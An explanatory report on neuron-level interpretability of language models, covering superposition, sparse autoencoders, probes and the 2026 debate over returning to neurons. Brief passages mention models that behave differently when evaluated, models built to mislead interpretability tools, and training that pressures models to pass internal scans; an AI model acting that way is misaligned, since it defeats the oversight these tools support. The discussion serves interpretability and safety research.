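# Neuron-level interpretability as a basis for explainable and secure frontier AI

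## What it means to explain an AI model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Neuron-level interpretability tries to explain the network's individual hidden units, called neurons. Much of the practical interest is in frontier models, the most capable of their time, because companies and governments have to decide whether to release and trust them. Developers design the training process, but the process itself sets the billions of numbers inside these models, so people have to find out afterwards what those numbers do together.

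Neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and early work matched many of them to recognisable concepts. Later findings led much of the field to use other units, but in late 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons. Readers need to know what a language model consists of to follow that dispute and judge whether either side has something others could rely on.

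### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. The embedding is the starting state of that token's residual stream, a list of numbers that every later layer reads and updates by adding to its values.

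Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. This lets a pronoun late in a sentence pick up information about a name near the beginning. The MLP works on each token's list separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

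*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the design and several of its consequences. Since layers only add to the stream, its final state is the sum of the original embedding and everything the heads and MLPs wrote, so one can ask what each term contributed. The embedding alone can pass straight to the output and make "Obama" more likely after "Barack", without the help of any layer. The stream is also crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers.

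Neurons are a less arbitrary unit of explanation than the coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate those coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so the 17th number in the stream need not mean anything in particular. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. That makes a neuron a real part of the model, but doesn't guarantee that it does anything a person can describe.

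### A single neuron

Most current open-weight models use a gated neuron, a design that comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models all have it, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes. Write x for the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. The neuron has two learned input vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and its activation is a single number:

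activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The dot products g·x and u·x measure how far the stream points along each vector. SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. It returns nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is large and negative.

Suppose g·x = 2 and u·x = −1.5. Then σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) ≈ −2.64. The neuron also has a fixed output vector, w, and adds its activation times w to the residual stream, here −2.64w. If w raises the score of some word, adding −2.64w lowers it. If g·x is −6 instead and u·x stays at −1.5, SiLU(−6) is about −0.015 and the activation is about 0.02, so the gate is nearly closed and the neuron adds almost nothing.

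SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a sizable activation nearly always comes from an open gate and has the same sign as u·x. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can have quite different functions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each neuron as two units because, at high activations, the positive pole responds to the sum of the two input vectors and the negative pole to their difference. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. In practice, the neuron therefore adds −w, which corresponds to the token "John".

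### Explaining an answer and explaining a computation

One can explain a model's answer without looking inside the model. Deleting each word of the prompt in turn and checking whether the answer changes shows which inputs mattered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, associates this approach with explaining why a model made one particular decision. Mechanistic work aims to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. The review defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

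A model can reach correct answers by a different method from the one a person would use. For modular addition (adding as on a clock face), a person adds and carries. Researchers found that a small transformer had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect. Correct answers alone don't distinguish the two methods, but the methods might fail in different places. Someone who assumed the model used the human method could then look for failures in the wrong places.

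Many models write out their reasoning before answering. This chain of thought is text that the model produced, so it counts as an output here. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not entirely match the process behind the answer. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Many unfaithful explanations are plausible, so the field needs experiments as well as descriptions.

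### Ablation, and neurons with several jobs

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off and see what changes. They usually set its activation to zero, though some substitute its average value or its value from another prompt. In a related method, activation patching, researchers run the model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with its value on "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This identifies the components behind the difference between the two prompts, but gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

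Ablation can also remove many activations at once. Tigges and colleagues took the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which neurons sit in blocks called experts, and removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every pass. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. By this measure, the model's predictions depend mostly on a small fraction of strong activations. But the figure is an average and can hide a large loss on some rare task, so it is only a reason to look at strong activations first.

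An ablation is harder to interpret than to run. When researchers remove one component, others often seem to compensate, which researchers have called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler account. In its experiments, four open models judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened the signal in these core neurons, then reversed it, while measuring what other components contributed. In Gemma-2-9B, one later neuron started out opposing the correct verdict and ended up supporting it. A single before-and-after comparison would suggest a backup that switches on when the core signal is lost, but the neuron's contribution changed roughly in a straight line as the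 signal changed. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 showed a reliable slope of this kind. Most of these oppose the core signal all the time, and removing the signal ends that opposition. An ablation can therefore understate how much a component matters and make other components look like backups when they are not.

Another problem is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Switching off such a neuron disturbs all its functions at once, and no short label describes it. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. But a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses may be related after all. The "John" neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking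 tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the same name both times.

### The argument for reading the internals

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is a prominent argument for making this kind of research part of how companies test their models. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models and has one of the larger interpretability teams, and he says openly in the essay that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from the work. The general argument, which others also make, has four premises.

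1. A model's outputs, including its written reasoning, are not enough to judge it by. Amodei compares testing for deception through conversation to asking a person whether they are a terrorist: one may learn something, but it is an unreliable method. The problem has since become more concrete. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that models "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". Written reasoning helps, though less than it did.

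2. People can read the internals. In one sense this is trivial, since anyone who holds the weights can record every activation, something no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Putting the numbers into human terms is another matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still list polysemantic neurons among the obstacles. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published two months later, argues that the field misread its original evidence and that most neurons in modern models are legible.

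3. People can check the readings. If a description of a neuron is right, it should predict when the neuron fires and what happens after an ablation. Interventions make this possible in principle, and the trouble with counterweights shows how a careless check can go wrong.

4. Checked readings lead to better decisions. The evidence in Amodei's essay is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Some help is a low bar, however. Sharkey and colleagues reported in 2025 that in fair comparisons with other methods, on tasks that the researchers had not hand-picked, such tools had not proved consistently useful.

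The conclusion requires all four. Correctly interpreting a neuron does not help a company that would have made the same decision anyway, and a decision based on an interpretation nobody has checked may be worse than one based on the model's behaviour alone.

Amodei's essay set out Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also imagined a later "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, from a tendency to deceive to vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). He said he would bet strongly on its arrival within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On his dates, the scan could arrive years after the systems that most need it, and he called the situation a race.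 The 2027 goal is hard to assess because the essay doesn't define "most" or "reliably".

He asked more researchers to join the field and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He wanted governments to regulate lightly. He opposed a legal duty to scan models, since nobody could yet specify what such a law should require, and proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also supported export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give democracies some time to work on interpretability. In a footnote, he said developers should treat interpretability like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train production models against its results, because a scan is useless as an independent check on a model trained to pass it.

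### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering a network into three steps. One of these, decomposition, means choosing how to divide the network into parts. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are the obvious candidates, but a second model can learn new units from the network's activations.

Description means forming a hypothesis about what each part does, ideally covering both what activates it and what effect it has. The most common method is to collect the texts on which a part is most active and look for a shared theme. This takes little effort but can mislead. People who applied it to the language model BERT assigned very different meanings to the same internal direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

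Researchers validate a hypothesis by testing its predictions, such as the activations on new text or the result of an ablation. In one demanding test, a team that thought it understood the curve detectors in an image network built replacements by hand and put them in the network. If a prediction fails, the researcher revisits the description or the choice of parts. According to the review, researchers in the field have commonly made the mistake of treating hypotheses as conclusions without validating them.

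Some work goes in the opposite direction, starting with a concept, such as deception, and looking for it inside the model. Researchers often use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the model's activations. Probes need labelled examples, and they pick up correlations. They can also detect information that the model never uses.

### What a standard tool has to do

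Laboratories can use an interpretability method long before anyone else should depend on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed whether the claims of four families of methods are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family met all three criteria. Five tests are more useful for a tool meant to inform releases and audits of frontier models, because they also cover cost and deliberate attempts to defeat the tool.

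The tool must be faithful. Its explanations have to match what the model computed, and interventions have to bear them out.

An explanation must have known coverage, meaning its users know what share of the model's computation or behaviour it accounts for. Amodei reports in his essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If so, the concepts found would be about 3% of the total or less, and a search that found no sign of deception among them would leave the rest unexamined.

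Other people must be able to reproduce an explanation of a model's internals. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the premise that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, and measures how much claims about a model's internal circuits vary when analysts make different but defensible choices. The claims varied too much to serve as regulatory evidence, and holding any single choice constant did not solve the problem.

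A method for explaining a model from the inside must be practical at frontier scale. Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 442,368 neurons (36 layers of 12,288). The *Neuron Persona Library* is a website that records how the model answers "Who are you?" when one neuron at a time is pushed up or down. It needed 1,891,603 replies to cover all the neurons for that one question.

An explanation must also hold up when someone tries to defeat it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which researchers deliberately built models that produce misleading pictures of what their components respond to, and other work in which an adversary could make a model display any map of important inputs they chose. Training that rewards a model when a scan of its internals finds no problems puts the same pressure on the explanation, whether or not the developer intended it.

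## Choosing what to explain: the case for learned features

Sharkey and colleagues compare early work on single neurons to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. Polysemantic neurons, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts, made that approach hard to sustain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals very little about what the model is doing.

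Mainly because of superposition, most researchers concluded that the meaningful units were directions in activation space, each typically involving many neurons, and began training second models to find them.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction. The further an activation points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. A model can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap, but then each active concept slightly changes the measured strength of others.

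Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Take three concepts, A, B and C, and give them arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the arrows for the active concepts. We can read a concept back by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's arrow, then applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

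| Active concepts | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes all of it. With two active, each registers at half its true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as when nothing is active.

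The value of this arrangement depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. When any of them is active, two or more are active together only about 1% of the time. If each were active half the time instead, two or more would be active together more often than one alone. Most concepts are rare in text. Hardly any sentence mentions both Hebrew grammar and the Golden Gate Bridge, so a language model loses little by letting those two overlap.

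Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements without being told to. They gave a network two dimensions to store five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are then 72° apart, so one active concept produces a reading of about +0.31 for each neighbour. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this interference, because it removes only negative readings. The network can subtract a fixed amount before the ReLU, but this also reduces the true readings. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

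Larger spaces can represent many more concepts, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, only a limited number of concepts can be active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a result showing that if a single linear map has to recover every combination, the required width grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts. Doubling that number therefore requires almost four times the width.

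If models do store concepts this way, a layer with more concepts than neurons can't give each its own neuron, so polysemantic neurons are inevitable. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found them in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain this with a hypothetical model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one input, the model can predict that input's next token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence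 of superposition by itself, and researchers can't avoid polysemanticity just by making activations sparse.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to separate the features that a model packs into the same neurons. Researchers train it on the model's activations, usually at one layer, without changing the model itself.

The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of a large number of learned features. Feature i has its own input vector e_i and offset b_i:

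f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The directions d_i have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

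The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. An autoencoder that has learned A, B and C can represent the activation (1, 0) as 1 × A or as 2A + B + C, because A, B and C sum to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active concept. The penalty also pulls all strengths below their true values. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. This TopK design is now common.

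The autoencoder learns a set of unnamed directions, often called a dictionary, without being given a list of concepts to find. People or other models then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

A transcoder has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the activations going into an MLP layer and learns to predict the activations coming out. Its features therefore represent a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe the model's state at one point. This makes transcoders more useful for attribution graphs, which trace how one component influences another. Crosscoders extend the approach to several layers at once.

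### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested the method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, which is about the simplest language model that has neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of the researchers then rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each one out of 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation of it, how specific the explanation was, and how well it matched both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely.

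The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12. This result did much to move the field away from neurons, though the evidence was narrow. A single rater, who was also an author, scored 162 features and neurons in a tiny model that lacked the gated neurons of current models. He rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when only their strongest activations are examined. This precaution is sensible, but it gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones, and when Tigges and colleagues pruned a modern Qwen model, their results suggested that weak activations add little to its predictions. An automated test showed a smaller gap. Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each unit to predict which tokens the unit would promote.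 Its predictions were correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

The features also recurred in a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. This was some of the best early evidence that the method was finding real features.

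In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people use, applying it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

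Some of the features were abstract. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The researchers tested this second feature by steering, or fixing it at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set it to three times its normal maximum, Claude produced a false error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. These values are far outside the normal range, so the results are clearer evidence of what the feature can do than of what it usually does.

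The team also checked whether these features merely duplicated individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Coverage was much less impressive. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features, so Amodei's figure of "over 30 million" concepts appears to include the dead ones. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often the concept occurred in the data. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features. They thought it likely that the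 full set of features was orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding all of them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had. This matters for safety because such a dictionary is likely to miss rare, dangerous behaviours.

### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure what a dictionary leaves out by replacing the real activation in a running model with the dictionary's reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

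Returns to computing power diminish steeply, and a model trained with a tenth of it can still be quite good, so this result doesn't mean that the dictionary captured 10% of GPT-4. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the more common measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their 4,096 features uses the same kind of baseline, though for a single MLP layer.

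Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that much of the missing part can be predicted from the original activation, which suggests that the dictionaries systematically miss some structure. Researchers who trace circuits sometimes include the missing part as an "error node", which keeps the arithmetic right but leaves everything inside the node unexplained.

### Different dictionaries from one model

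Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The next had three: one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

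Feature splitting of this kind can be informative, as in the base64 case. A related problem, called absorption, is more clearly a flaw. A dictionary may contain a feature for "begins with e" that stays off for "elephant" because the elephant feature encodes that information instead. The first feature's label looks right and fits almost every example, but anyone using the feature as a detector would miss "elephant" without warning.

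The sparsity penalty can also favor features that don't match the model's own concepts. In the two-dimensional example, representing the activation for A and B together as A + B incurs a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature for "A and B", in the direction (0.5, 0.87), represents the same activation with a penalty of only λ. If the two concepts often occur together, training can favor adding that feature even though the model represents only A and B.

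Retraining a dictionary also gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses.

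Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account, at least for a small model. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction within about 46° of it. A match that close is unlikely to happen by chance, because random directions in the layer's high-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90° apart. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features either reappeared in nearly every run or, in a smaller number of cases, in almost none.

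The unstable features mattered much less. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mostly mentioned word fragments, capitals or punctuation. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided the region differently. The researchers also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

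Two auditors who want to reach the same conclusion about a model could agree to use only features that recur. However, the small effect of unstable features is an average over ordinary text, so an auditor looking for a rare behaviour would still want to know whether a rarely active feature matters when it is active.

### Whether there is a list to find

The case for learned features assumes that a model has definite features to recover. Steering and the success of simple probes are good evidence for the weak version of this claim, that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that a person could state. If this were true, someone could in principle complete a safety review of a model by listing every feature and checking whether any was dangerous.

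There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies that found it false for some models, and others showing that the arrangement of features carries information that a list of them leaves out. It is also unclear what counts as a single concept. A dictionary could contain one feature for "dog", one for each breed, or one for each photograph, and the method doesn't determine how finely to divide them. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate feature to every activation it has seen, which would reconstruct those activations perfectly without explaining them.

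Some parts of a model's computation may have no meaning in terms of the text. A loop counter in a program makes sense only to someone who knows what the loop does, and a model may well have similar internal variables. If a feature represents such a variable, looking for a theme in the texts that activate it would be the wrong way to understand it.

Another objection is that a system's behaviour can reflect knowledge that is not stored as a separate item. A chess program can follow the rule for how knights move because of the way its parts work together, without containing anything that represents the rule. Finding a feature also does not fully explain how the model works. A model with a feature for Arabic text might recognise Arabic by its letters or by its grammar, which would be very different mechanisms.

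Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that there is an ideal set of features which an unlimited dictionary would find, but they took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features. In its later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic team said it was unsure whether finding all the features was "even the right frame". Learned features can be useful even if no ideal set exists, because an approximate description can still help someone with a task. The more practical test is whether it helps more than the alternatives do.

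### DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran that test. Their team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and they reasoned that if the method would eventually help with hard problems, it should already make possible something that was hard before.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A detector took the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 as input and had to recognise harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguised them. It also had to pass innocent requests that only looked harmful, such as one to count the words in an alarming text. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were new to the detector. They expected learned features to do well on this last group, because a detector built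 on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in the training data.

The baseline was a plain linear probe, which weighs all the numbers in the activation directly. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

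No single feature could match this, even on the training data. A combination of about 20 features could fit the training data and did well on the validation set, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, to see whether the information the detector needed had survived. The loss was less than 0.001 on the training data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the chat-trained autoencoder. So part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded some of that information.

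The team lowered the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders, but reported one success with them. The features had shown that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed this flaw in the data before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from what the features had revealed.

Even this advantage may not be unique. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on many datasets and found that simple methods could also uncover such flaws. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about that project, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

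Defenders of learned features have some reasonable answers. A team at Anthropic found that these features were slightly better for detecting biology-related misuse when the detector used each feature's highest value across the prompt. DeepMind's researchers tried the same thing and gained little, but they suspected that in their task the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message. They also listed several explanations for their result that would not mean the method itself is flawed. For example, the model might not represent "harmful intent" as a simple concept, or better autoencoders might find it.

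More importantly, the test favoured probes, since a method that learns from labels should be expected to win when it has thousands of labelled examples of a known concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* defended features on other grounds, arguing that a dictionary needs to be trained only once and can show researchers associations they hadn't thought to look for. When the Anthropic team built directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature, they couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The argument is fair, but it makes the method harder to test. A probe can be scored on labelled examples, but a surprising discovery is valuable only if it is true, which someone has to check by other means.

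### How researchers use them in 2026

Sparse autoencoders remain a standard research tool. Gerasimov and colleagues still called them central to mechanistic interpretability in June 2026, but researchers' aims have changed. They now mostly use learned features to look for hypotheses about an odd behaviour or for flaws in a dataset, then test what they find with other methods. They also use features to steer models, and transcoder features to build attribution graphs. For a known risk with plenty of labelled examples, a linear probe is usually the better choice.

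The compute needed to train dictionaries also limits who can use them. A dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full account of a model needs at least one dictionary per layer. An outside auditor would have to train a new set for each model or trust the developer's. Neurons are available to anyone who has the model's weights.

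## Choosing what to explain: the case for single neurons

Free access to neurons is an advantage only if people can understand them, and in 2023 it seemed they mostly couldn't. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the same year, a project at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

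Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project. He had earlier helped find some of the examples that persuaded the field that neurons were hopelessly tangled. His 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that he and others misread those examples. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and the connections between them without first training a second model to untangle them. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

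His argument starts with an image model from 2014 and ends with current language models. The evidence is strongest for the image model, so much of his argument depends on whether the findings also hold for language models.

### Two famous examples from an image model

Early interpretability researchers used InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, as a standard test case. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts comes from this network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the dispute, Cammarata now contends that this neuron detects a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers were wrong to describe it in terms of objects.

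Almost any two objects have some shape in common, so finding a shared theme afterwards is weak evidence. But we can test the V-shape reading, because if it is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron, and a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not.

The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. The network had a car feature whose signal seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons later in the network. They interpreted this as superposition. They thought the network had too few neurons, so it stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it.

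Storing a concept this way is useful only if something retrieves it, and Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

That leaves the field without its best-known natural example of superposition among neurons. Superposition may still occur there, since the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained did store five concepts in two dimensions. But the researchers deliberately gave those networks fewer dimensions than concepts, so the result is better evidence that training can produce superposition than that it usually does.

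### The retrained network

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The usual explanation was that the network had more concepts than neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the neurons look less interpretable than they were. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

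This is the most persuasive evidence in the essay because it comes from an experiment. If a shortage of neurons had caused them to combine unrelated things, a network with as many neurons, trained on the same pictures, should have done so about as often. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

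Somebody still has to judge what counts as "easily interpretable", and a blind rating like the one Bricken and colleagues used would make the figure more convincing. The size of InceptionV1's original last layer is also a reason to expect its neurons to be easier to interpret than a language model's. The layer has 1,024 channels (the image-model equivalent of neurons) for 1,000 categories, or about one per category. That supports Cammarata's view that lack of room was not the problem in InceptionV1, but it also makes the network a poor guide to language models, which handle far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. The smallest retrained versions are more relevant because they had less room, though they still only classified photographs.

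### How one neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. He attributes most of these cases to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to its original trigger, and then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it during training would show how each trigger led to the next.

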